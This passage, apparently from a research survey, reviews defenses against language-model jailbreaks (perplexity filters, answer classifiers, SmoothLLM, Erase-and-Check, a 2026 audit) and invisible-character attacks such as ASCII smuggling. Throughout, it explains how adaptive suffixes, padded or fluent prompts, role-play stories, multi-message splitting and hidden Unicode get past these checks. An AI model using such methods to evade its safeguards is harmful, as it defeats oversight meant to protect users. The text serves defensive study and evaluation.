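They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets. Most of the prompts had a much lower perplexity than the attacks, but some scored ten times as high. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, particularly if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. The best single threshold was 997, at which the filter would have blocked "This film is goodd".

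Prompt length helped separate attacks from ordinary prompts. A suffix attack is fairly long because it includes a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. It reached 94.2% on a combined score that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

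The same classifier caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, which were ordinary prose and scored about the same as ordinary prompts. This failure matters more than the four missed suffixes because people were already using handwritten jailbreaks before GCG existed. The expectation that a jailbreak would look like gibberish came from GCG and did not hold for the older attacks.

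### Ordinary prompts that look strange

Jain and colleagues ran both versions of the filter on AlpacaEval, a set of harmless instructions, to see how often they would block ordinary requests. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter blocked 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%. The rates depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity. The plain filter blocked 2.7% with one model and 11.1% with another, and the windowed filter blocked as many as 16.2%. The researchers concluded that rejecting about one in ten harmless requests would be unacceptable.

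The problem is worse if attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a suffix (an invented figure), and the filter catches every suffix but also blocks 6.3% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block 100 attacks and about 6,300 harmless prompts, so only one blocked prompt in 64 would be an attack. Going by Alon and Kamfonas's results, the false alarms would mostly affect people who write code, make typos or use a language that the scoring model handles badly.

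These rates partly reflect how Jain and colleagues chose their threshold. They based it on AdvBench, which consists of short, tidy English instructions, so it is strict for messier text. Mura and colleagues instead set the threshold to block only 0.5% of harmless prompts, and the filter still stopped GCG completely on every model they tested. This result is much better, but their sample contained only 600 harmless prompts, so the threshold depended on the three with the highest perplexity. The harmless prompts also came from datasets for training chatbots, which may be cleaner than what users type.

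### Attackers who expect the filter

The next question was whether an attacker could find a suffix that both worked and had a low perplexity. Jain and colleagues changed the GCG search to pursue both goals at once, with a weight α that set the importance of low perplexity:

(1 − α) × (loss for the compliant opening) + α × (loss for perplexity)

At α = 0.1, nearly all of the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on perplexity, the suffixes no longer worked as attacks. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%, and the attack's average success rate from 32% to 52%.

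Jain and colleagues took this as a real difference between text and images. An attacker can usually make an image meet an extra condition with further small adjustments, but the available text searches could not find suffixes that both worked and passed the filter. They added that better searches might change this. Another explanation is that the test attack was weak. Weak attacks had already made many image defenses look stronger than they were. Just shortening the suffix improved the attack, which suggests that better attacks were still possible.

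Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defenses on an artificial task in which a model fails if it writes the word "purple", so failures are indisputable. They trained three models to avoid the word, then added a filter based on perplexity and length. The models avoided the word in every test with ordinary GCG suffixes. Once the attackers took the filter into account, the models avoided it in only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases.

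The attackers lowered each prompt's average perplexity by putting a long stretch of predictable prose in front of it. Almost all of these prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the normal questions, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. This technique defeats any filter that scores the prompt as a whole. A windowed filter is less affected because it scores the prompt in sections, some of which still contain the nonsense.

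### Fluency as a rule for attackers

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) makes fluency an explicit part of the threat model. An attack counts only if its text is likely enough to pass a fluency filter, and the paper also records how much computing the attacker uses. This gives jailbreak researchers something like a norm bound, a shared limit under which they can compare attacks.

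To measure fluency, they counted how often pairs of neighboring words occur in a trillion tokens of text. (Strictly speaking, the pairs consist of tokens.) In its simplest form, the probability of a word depends only on the word before it:

p(next word | previous word) = count(previous word, next word) / count(previous word)

For example, if "film" appeared a million times and "is" followed it 50,000 times, the probability of "is" after "film" would be 5%. These probabilities then go into the same perplexity formula as before. The resulting score is the same whichever chatbot is under attack, whereas perplexities from different language models are not comparable. The score is also easy to explain, because anyone can look up which word pair made a prompt look unusual. But a text can consist entirely of common pairs and still make no sense, so this is a loose definition of fluency.

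Boreiko and colleagues then adapted existing attacks to stay within the limit. The average success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 89% to 82%. They also criticized the adaptive attacks in Jain and colleagues' study. The two studies used different filters, and a filter based on word pairs may be easier to pass than one based on a full language model, so 82% and 20% are not directly comparable. Still, the small drop makes it likely that the filter seemed strong in 2023 in large part because the attacks were weak.

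A fluency limit, unlike a norm bound, is realistic only for systems with a particular defense. The norm bound was a stand-in for human eyesight, which exists whether or not anyone defends the system, but a jailbreaker needs to write fluently only if the system has a fluency filter. The limit is useful for comparing attacks on systems with such a filter, while developers of systems without one still have to worry about gibberish attacks.

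### Attacks in readable language

Later attacks differ greatly in how well they get past a filter. Mura and colleagues tested several of them against their sliding-window filter with 159 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023.

| Attack | Type of prompt | Length added to the request | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
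| None | Plain request | 0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG | Nonsense suffix | 106% | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| SAA | Long template with a suffix | 2,637% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN | Long fluent template | 4,679% | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| TAP | Rewritten by a language model | 647% | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| PAIR | Rewritten by a language model | 521% | 66.0% | 18.9% |
| LatentBreak | A few words replaced | 6% | 74.8% | 66.7% |

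AutoDAN was designed to evade perplexity filters, and its prompts do have low average perplexity. Mura and colleagues attribute this to the long, fluent template, which hides short stretches of unusual text. Prompts rewritten by a language model also contained such stretches, though fewer of them set off the filter.

Length may explain part of this. The filter scores a text by its highest-scoring window, and a longer text has more windows that could score high. A harmless prompt dozens of times as long as a normal request might set off the filter too. Comparing the attacks with harmless prompts of the same length would show how much of the detection comes from strange wording.

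The LatentBreak attack replaces a few words of the request with others of similar meaning, so it hardly lengthens the prompt and adds no separate string to find. The filter blocked few of its successful attacks on any model, but some models resisted the attack even without the filter. Against gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time without the filter and 9.4% with it. The attack also needs access to the model's internals, and Mura and colleagues did not test whether its prompts work on other models.

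Suffixes can also be fluent. Li and Liu's search, which needs less compute, chooses tokens to which the model itself assigns high probability, and most of the resulting suffixes resemble polite chatbot phrases. Their median perplexity was 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG suffixes. Li and Liu tested a filter that blocked whole prompts with a perplexity above 1,000. Averaged over 13 open models, with eight suffixes to try per request, the attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 1.0% for GCG but only from 76.9% to 76.0% for the fluent suffixes.

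Suffixes of random characters also mostly passed the filter, which lowered their success rate only from 54.4% to 52.7%. Anyone would recognize them as nonsense, but their average perplexity was 871, below the threshold. A threshold that works against GCG can therefore miss other kinds of gibberish. Li and Liu followed every suffix with a short, ordinary phrase that encourages compliance, which accounts for some of the success. The fluent suffixes transferred poorly to Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer commercial model, which complied with 5.4% of requests, not significantly more than the 4.0% with the ordinary phrase alone.

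Like the results on harmful messages that language models rewrote, these results suggest that defenders should look for signs other than how improbable the text is.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change partway through the prompt. They measure *entropy*, which is high when the model considers many different next tokens plausible. Perplexity depends on the token that actually comes next, while entropy describes the model's uncertainty before it appears. The detector takes its normal level from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before the user's text. For each user token t, it calculates how far the entropy is above or below that level, Zₜ, and keeps a running total:

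Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The total returns to zero after an isolated jump if the following tokens have low entropy. If entropy stays high, the total keeps growing until it sets off an alarm. The researchers tested this on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five existing attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts with matching perplexities, so a simple perplexity threshold had no advantage. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The new detector scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter, and the two tied on one model.

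This is a modest improvement on a difficult test. The detector still assumes the attack is a suffix that begins at some point in the prompt. A handwritten jailbreak or a request with a few replaced words may have no such point. An attacker who knows about the detector could also search for suffixes that keep entropy steady.

### Checking the answer instead

Another option is to ignore the prompt's style and check the chatbot's reply. Li and Liu tested this with Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that detects harmful text. It blocked 52% to 56% of responses whether the suffix was random, GCG gibberish or fluent. According to Li and Liu, the rates were similar because the classifier evaluates the harmful content of the answer, which does not depend on how the suffix looks.

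| Suffix | Success without defense | With perplexity filter | With answer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Fluent | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter did better than the classifier against GCG and much worse against the other two attacks. Using both defenses kept GCG's success rate at or below 1.0% but left that of fluent suffixes at about 17%, almost the same as with the classifier alone. Fluent suffixes still did best against the classifier. Li and Liu attribute this to the suffixes' variety, since the eight tended to fail on different requests and the attacker needed only one to work.

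Kim and colleagues explain the appeal of checking answers by dividing a defense into a definition of harmful output and a way to enforce it. In their artificial task, an answer counts as harmful if it contains the word "purple", so a program can enforce the definition perfectly by searching each answer for that word. Defenses that work on the prompt have to guess which prompts will produce the word, and attackers can exploit wrong guesses.

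Real harm has no exact definition, and Kim and colleagues showed that tests that ignore this can mislead. They filtered the answers of five models with Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a text is. Toxicity on a standard benchmark, which had ranged from 32% to 92.1%, fell to zero. But the benchmark also used Perspective API to measure toxicity, so the filter could not fail. When they filtered one model's answers with the classifier from HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, the classifier rejected 64.3% of the model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions, and the model's score on those questions fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

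An answer classifier can therefore block even more harmless use than a perplexity filter. It also adds cost and delay, because the chatbot must write at least part of the answer before the classifier can check it, and users may have to wait for text that would otherwise appear word by word. Attackers can also adapt by getting the chatbot to give harmful information in a form the classifier does not recognize, but this is harder than changing the style of the prompt because the answer must still be useful to them.

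### What a perplexity filter can still do

Perplexity remains a good way to detect strings from searches like GCG, including when someone uses it against a model's owner. Some developers keep secret prompts, called fingerprints, that make their model reply in a recognizable way, so they can tell if somebody else is running a copy. One scheme creates these prompts with a search based on GCG, so someone with a stolen copy can avoid exposure by refusing all high-perplexity prompts. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used a small language model to score 128 fingerprints and a sample of real user messages, and perplexity separated them almost perfectly.

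A perplexity filter takes little compute, because a small model only has to read the prompt once. It also stops people who just run published GCG code, and anyone who wants to get past it has to use a method that produces readable text. Google has tested a perplexity filter as a defense for Gemini. Jain and colleagues suggest using the scores to find malicious users, or passing suspicious prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them, which would make false alarms less harmful. Alon and Kamfonas also think malicious users are worth detecting even when their attacks fail, since they may try again with something better.

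Using a filter to reduce calls to a more expensive classifier is riskier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, and tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. This avoided 42.2% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 33.8% of the calls to the second, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.73 for the combined system. But prompts that the detector labels normal never reach the classifier. If developers used perplexity in the same way, handwritten jailbreaks and fluent suffixes would be among the prompts most likely to skip the classifier. It would be safer to run the classifier on every prompt and use high perplexity only as a reason to look more closely.

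## Defenses that assume the attack is a short, fragile string

A perplexity filter works only if the attack looks unusual. In September and October 2023, two teams proposed chatbot defenses that alter the prompt, regardless of how it looks. SmoothLLM makes several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the chatbot's answers. Erase-and-Check deletes words from the end and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. Both have a mathematical guarantee, called a *certificate*, which holds only if the attack is a separate piece of text added to the harmful request.

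Many jailbreaks that people share online don't contain a short, fragile string. A *semantic jailbreak* is written in fluent language and works through its meaning, for example by asking the chatbot to play a character who answers every question. Neither certificate covers semantic jailbreaks, but the defenses might still help against them.

### Garbling copies and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fragility of the nonsense suffixes that GCG finds by automated search. These suffixes worked on 98% of harmful requests for Vicuna and about half for Llama 2, both open models from 2023. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced the success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

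SmoothLLM uses this fragility as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defense doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. Get the chatbot's answer to each copy, and have another program judge whether that answer is a jailbreak.
3. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the safe answers.

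The certificate requires the suffix to be *k-unstable*, which means that the jailbreak fails if k or more characters of the suffix change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a randomly garbled copy gets a safe answer. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies do:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, at least five must get a safe answer.

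| Chance that one copy gets a safe answer (α) | Chance that the vote does |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% |

Voting therefore helps when most copies break the attack and hurts when few do. At α = 0.3, for example, a single copy would be safer than the vote. Adding copies strengthens both effects. With twenty copies, the defense succeeds 99.9% of the time at α = 0.8 and less than 0.001% of the time at α = 0.1.

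For a k-unstable suffix, α is the chance that at least k of the changed characters are in the suffix. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, with about 96 in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, and on average about nine of those are in the suffix. α is about 0.8 if eight changes are enough to break the suffix, and about 0.99 if five are enough.

A role-play story has no fragile suffix for random character changes to break. People can usually follow a story with one letter in ten replaced, and a capable language model often can too. If the changes don't affect the meaning, α is just the chance that the model would have refused the unaltered story.

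SmoothLLM did reduce the success of some fluent attacks. Robey and colleagues tested it on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed. GCG's average success rate fell from 23.75% to 0.75%. The average for PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request until the chatbot complies, fell from 53% to 21.25%, though PAIR still succeeded 47% of the time on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4. A perplexity filter reduced PAIR's average only to 35.75%.

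The defense also takes more computation, since the chatbot has to answer each prompt several times, and garbling makes harmless questions harder to answer. With twenty copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defense also needs a program to recognize jailbroken answers. A developer who trusted that program could run it on a single answer to the ungarbled prompt and block whatever it flagged.

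### Suffixes that survive a few changes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really are k-unstable. They changed more and more characters and measured how often the attack still worked on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted this curve to the success rate after k changes:

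success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 31% with no changes and 4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. The original condition is therefore only approximately true, even for the suffixes that inspired it. PAIR's prompts lost their effect more slowly and leveled off at a higher level. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to the prompts working through their meaning.

They propose a weaker condition, in which an attack with at least k changed characters may still succeed with probability up to ε. In their example, an organization wants the defense to succeed 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 0.05. The curve then gives k = 6, and they recommend ten copies.

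This describes how suffixes behave more accurately, but the curve must be measured separately for each model and type of attack, so the result is a forecast for attacks like those already measured. A certificate is valuable mainly because it covers attacks nobody has tried yet, and the weaker version loses much of that coverage.

### Deleting the end of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called Erase-and-Check. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. If the filter flags any version, the defense labels the whole prompt harmful.

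Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a 15-token request. After 20 deletions, exactly the original request remains. If the filter recognizes that request, the defense catches the attack, whatever the suffix said. For a harmful request P and a suffix s of at most d tokens:

P(Erase-and-Check flags P + s) ≥ P(the filter flags P)

Erase-and-Check's guarantee covers any suffix that is short enough, even one that is fluent and not fragile, so the method can catch suffixes that a perplexity filter would miss.

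Kumar and colleagues could also calculate the guarantee without running any attacks, because it depends only on how well the filter recognizes plain harmful requests. Llama 2, used as a filter, recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests. A small classifier trained for the task recognized all 120 in its test set.

Each deletion adds another chance of a false alarm, because a harmless question can look harmful without its ending, as "How do I build a bomb shelter?" does without its last word. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of harmless prompts and the trained classifier about 98%. However, ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and they averaged only about 15 tokens, so many deletions left little or nothing to check. Long everyday prompts would be a more demanding test.

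The same argument applies to text inserted elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. One variant deletes every continuous block up to a given length. Another covers extra tokens scattered through the prompt by deleting every combination of tokens up to a given size. With the fast classifier, checking combinations of up to two tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and checking up to six took 28 seconds.

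Now suppose the attack is a 400-token story. It opens by introducing a group of experts who must answer anything they are asked, and the harmful question comes up later in their conversation. Deleting the last 20 tokens leaves most of the story, while deleting the last 200 may remove the question and leave only the set-up. Deleting tokens from the end can never isolate the question, because the set-up comes before it.

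Deleting blocks from anywhere in the text wouldn't necessarily help either, because the defense would have to remove hundreds of tokens, probably from both sides of the question. If the attacker has spread the request across several characters' lines, no deletion would leave a plain version of it. The filter might still recognize the story as harmful, but it could have done so without the deletions.

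An attacker can leave the guarantee's scope just by writing a long introduction to the request. This takes no knowledge of machine learning.

### An audit with jailbreaks from the internet

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses against semantic jailbreaks on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which they ran on a local workstation. They took most of the 100 single-message jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and wrote some themselves. The study produced 13,800 records.

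Besides SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and a perplexity filter, the audit covered three other defenses:

- Semantic Smoothing paraphrases, summarizes or otherwise rewrites several copies of the prompt, then takes a vote.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several such copies.
- A sequential monitor watches a conversation and raises an alarm when harmful intent seems to build up.

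Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), a team that includes all four of SmoothLLM's designers, introduced Semantic Smoothing in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They considered SmoothLLM's protection against fluent jailbreaks only moderate, and suggested that summarizing the prompt might remove the fictional setting that misleads the model. But in their own example, the summary still presents the crime as part of a story.

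Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defense assumes and how it should fail if the assumption is wrong. They report that they fixed these predictions before looking at the results. They predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often against SmoothLLM as without a defense, that attacks would succeed equally often at every Erase-and-Check deletion depth, and that the perplexity filter would detect almost none of them.

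The audit defines semantic jailbreaks as fluent prompts with no short part whose removal would make them harmless. Such prompts fail the certificates' conditions by definition, so the audit could test whether the defenses still help outside those conditions, but it could not show that a certificate was false.

The table gives the percentage of single-message attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
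|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

On average, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check made almost no difference. Erase-and-Check's mean was 13.16% whether the researchers deleted about 40, 118 or 198 tokens. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Pratap and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses protects consistently against these attacks, that some make models less safe, and that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense.

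### Differences that may be noise

Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defense. No defense could improve on that, so random variation could only make the defenses look harmful on those models, which account for 20 of the 30 combinations of model and defense. Pratap and colleagues point out that attack success rose above the undefended level in 11 of the 30. In the ten combinations with Phi-4 or Granite, it fell six times and rose four times.

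The perplexity filter's results happen to show how noisy the success rates are. Its detector never flagged anything, yet the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5%. The rise must therefore come from something else, such as variation in the model's answers or in how the judge scored them. On Phi-4, the rate fell from 24% to 11% under the same filter. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records, which may explain the fall on Phi-4 but not the rise on Gemma.

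This makes the audit's most striking result less certain. Phi-4's success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, but they did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The same test gives about 0.02 for Gemma's rise under the inactive detector, although it is unreliable with so few successes.

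Pratap and colleagues suggest that garbled text weakens Phi-4's refusals because the model learned to refuse requests written in cleaner text. They expect the effect to grow with more garbling but did not test this. Voting could also raise the jailbreak rate without weakening any refusals. If Phi-4 complies with a prompt 70% of the time, a vote over ten answers to that prompt returns a jailbreak 85% of the time.

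Misjudged answers are another possible explanation. When Robey and colleagues garbled 20% of the characters, the chatbot sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and their keyword-based judge counted this as a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues garbled only 10%, used a trained classifier as the judge and had people check some of its labels, so misjudged answers are less likely to explain their result. Running the undefended and defended models several times on the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

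Pratap and colleagues call the 14-point rise the largest single-turn effect in the study, but the attack success rate on Granite fell by 28 points under Self-Denoised Smoothing, a change much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). They dismiss this defense as adding noise, partly because attack success on Phi-4 rose by 12 points, but that rise was not statistically significant. The improvement on Granite deserves a repeat test as much as the harm to Phi-4 does.

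### Whether the audit tested the published defenses

The published version of Erase-and-Check either blocks a prompt or lets it through unchanged, so it cannot make a model comply with a request it would have refused. Yet DeepSeek went from 0% to 11% with the defense in place. Either the model's answers varied a lot between runs, or the audit implemented the defense differently, for example by giving the model shortened prompts to answer.

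The audit also reports 91 jailbreaks that the defense missed even though every shortened version was "unsafe". Under the published rule, a single flagged version is enough to block the prompt. If "unsafe" means the filter flagged the version, these misses should be impossible. If it refers to the model's answers, the audit measured something other than the published procedure.

An identical attack success rate at every depth is, by itself, weak evidence that the defense failed. Kumar and colleagues note that their guaranteed accuracy is the same for every maximum length, so a defense that works well could also produce identical rates. The audit's rate is more worrying because it is close to the undefended average, but that comparison depends on the same doubtful measurements. On Phi-4 and Granite together, the success rate fell from 40% to 31.5% under Erase-and-Check, the same drop as under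 the perplexity filter whose detector never fired.

The perplexity result is more convincing, although its 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be, because they combine the same 100 prompts with six models and five thresholds. The audit also doesn't report any test in which its detector caught a nonsense suffix, so the detector could be faulty. But the result fits Alon and Kamfonas's experience with handwritten jailbreaks, since ordinary prose should pass a perplexity filter.

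### Attacks spread over several messages

The audit tested the sequential monitor on 6,000 conversations in which an attacker split a harmful goal into four innocent-looking messages. The attack succeeded in 42.10% of them, and the monitor flagged only 12.11% of the successful attacks. Failure rates for the six models ranged from 5.0% for OLMo to 75.7% for DeepSeek.

Pratap and colleagues did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so it may have prevented many jailbreaks or none. Their results table compares the 42.10% with the 13.33% for undefended single messages, but these are different attacks. The comparison does suggest that a model's refusal of single messages poorly predicts how it will handle longer conversations, since DeepSeek refused all 100 single-message attacks but failed most often in the longer conversations.

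The audit's false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret. The audit counts an alarm as false if the conversation did not end in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 15.1% of those conversations. But if the conversations were all attacks, as the description implies, some of those alarms were correct, and even an alarm that stopped an attack in time would be counted as false.

The audited monitor also differed slightly from the one its designers had tested. The designers had not specified how to combine evidence from successive messages, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard statistical rule. Half of their records also came from a simple keyword scorer, and they do not report the two halves separately. The designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, and it is unclear from the audit how much of the difference comes from these choices.

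### Guarantees outside their conditions

One reply to this criticism is that the SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check papers state their scope. Robey and colleagues call the k-unstable condition a simplifying assumption and include it in the statement of their certificate. Kumar and colleagues define exactly which added text their defense covers and leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work. Alon and Kamfonas report what their classifier missed. Pratap and colleagues largely accept this point and describe the perplexity filter's result as "a deployment failure rather than a design failure".

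A counterexample to Erase-and-Check's guarantee would be a request that the filter reliably recognizes on its own but that gets past the defense when a suffix within the permitted length is added. The audit contains no such case, and the proof rules one out. A role-play story that gets through does not contradict the guarantee, which does not cover role-play stories.

SmoothLLM's position is weaker. Its certificate also follows from its assumption, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the assumption fails to some extent for ordinary GCG suffixes. A developer who quotes 99.4% from the voting formula may therefore overstate the protection even against the intended attack. (The paper's printed formula for α also miscounts the ways in which changes can fall in the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the correct count, as do the values of α given above.)

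The reply about scope also doesn't cover the broader claim by Robey and colleagues that SmoothLLM is a general-purpose defense applicable to "any" jailbreaking algorithm. They support this claim with experiments on PAIR, which are real evidence, but the certificate adds nothing to that evidence. A developer who sees both the certificate and the claim in the same paper could easily assume that the certificate supports the claim.

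A developer also can't tell from a prompt whether it meets the guarantee's conditions. If Erase-and-Check passes a prompt, the prompt may be harmless, the filter may have missed a plain request, or the attack may have a form the guarantee doesn't cover. The 92% figure applies only to harmful requests like those in the test set, with or without a short suffix. Without knowing what attackers will send, nobody can calculate what share of all jailbreaks the defense will stop.

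Pratap and colleagues recommend that developers write down the assumption behind a defense before deploying it, look for cases where the defense makes a model less safe, and test at least one attack spread over several messages. Their own study suggests that developers should also run the undefended model several times to see how much its results vary, and include a nonsense suffix that the defense is supposed to stop. If the suffix gets through, the developer may have installed the defense incorrectly, and its failure on role-play prompts would then be weak evidence against the method.

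## Characters that people cannot see

People can read synonym swaps, nonsense suffixes and role-play stories on a screen. Text can also contain characters that the screen doesn't show but that a language model still processes. An attacker can use them to change the model's input, and even a person who checks the text carefully will see nothing wrong.

### From stored text to the screen and to the model

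Computers store text as numbers. Most modern software follows Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. Boucher and Anderson explain in *Trojan Source* that a program displays this text by looking up each number, carrying out any layout instructions, and drawing the remaining characters using the shapes in a font. Some characters exist only to give layout instructions, so the program draws nothing for them.

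A language model's tokenizer converts the stored numbers that represent characters into tokens without displaying them, so an invisible character can reach the model like any other. It can also take up more of the model's input than a visible word. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues examined 256 invisible characters with the tokenizers of six models. More than 90% of the characters became three or four tokens each, while a common English word is often a single token.

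Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found that 130 had no visible effect, but cautioned that some of these may show up in other programs.

These characters have ordinary uses:

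- *Variation selectors* choose between versions of the character before them, such as a plain check mark and a colored one. After an ordinary letter they change nothing on the screen.
- *Joiners* and *non-joiners* control whether neighboring characters connect. Indic scripts use joiners, and so do emoji that combine several others.
- *Directional controls* set the display order when a text mixes Hebrew or Arabic with a language like English.
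- *Tag characters* once recorded which language a text was in. That use is obsolete, but garak's *Ascii Smuggling*, a documentation page for a tool that tests language models, notes that emoji still use them, for example in flags.

### From mistranslation to hidden instructions

Earlier attacks on text classifiers changed letters or words visibly, so they went unnoticed only if readers skimmed past the changes. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues changed the stored text while keeping its appearance the same or nearly the same. They added invisible characters, substituted look-alike letters from other alphabets, stored letters in a different order from the one displayed, and added text that the display then deletes.

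In one example, a translation system turned a sentence about sending money to account 1234 into a French sentence about account 4321. In another, a toxicity filter's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. A Google search for "The meaning of life" normally returned about 990 million results, but none after the researchers added invisible characters to the query.

Invisible characters suit someone who posts abuse even better than crude misspellings do, because the target reads the insult exactly as written. The researchers allowed up to five changes per text in most tests, but a text with fifty invisible characters would have looked the same. Capping the number of these characters therefore limits the attacker's options without making the attack harder to see.

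The invisible characters had no effect on three of the models tested, including IBM's toxicity classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers ignored the characters or that the models had learned to handle them in training. The other three kinds of change still reduced the IBM classifier's performance, by up to 75%.

Boucher and Anderson then applied the idea to software. They made source code appear on the screen in a different order from the one the computer follows. In their Python example, a function seems to deduct money from a bank account but stops before the deduction. They produced working examples in 12 programming languages. Closer reading doesn't help even an expert reviewer who is looking for problems, because the displayed code is correct.

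*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) extends this threat model to AI coding agents, which often ask a person to approve a command before they run it. The person may approve a command that differs from the one on the screen.

In all of these cases, the characters disrupted or rearranged visible text. With chatbots, they can also encode a separate message. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside in which ChatGPT followed invisible instructions in pasted text and generated an image. Security researchers call this technique *ASCII smuggling*.

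### Invisible jailbreaks

Gao and colleagues used invisible characters, which did not spell out a message, instead of the visible gibberish of a GCG suffix. They added 800 or 1,200 of these characters, called variation selectors, to each of 50 harmful requests and, as with GCG, searched for combinations that made a model begin its reply by complying.

| Model | Request alone | With random invisible characters | With optimized invisible characters |
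|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The table gives the share of requests that a GPT-4 model judged fully successful. It covers four small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the search relied on the probabilities these models assigned to the first word of a reply, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial chatbots.

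It is also unclear who the invisible characters are meant to fool. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the characters don't need to be hidden from the user. Visible attacks also already reached 100% success on three of the four models. The characters might go unnoticed by an employee who later reviews the conversation, but that employee would still see the harmful request in plain English.

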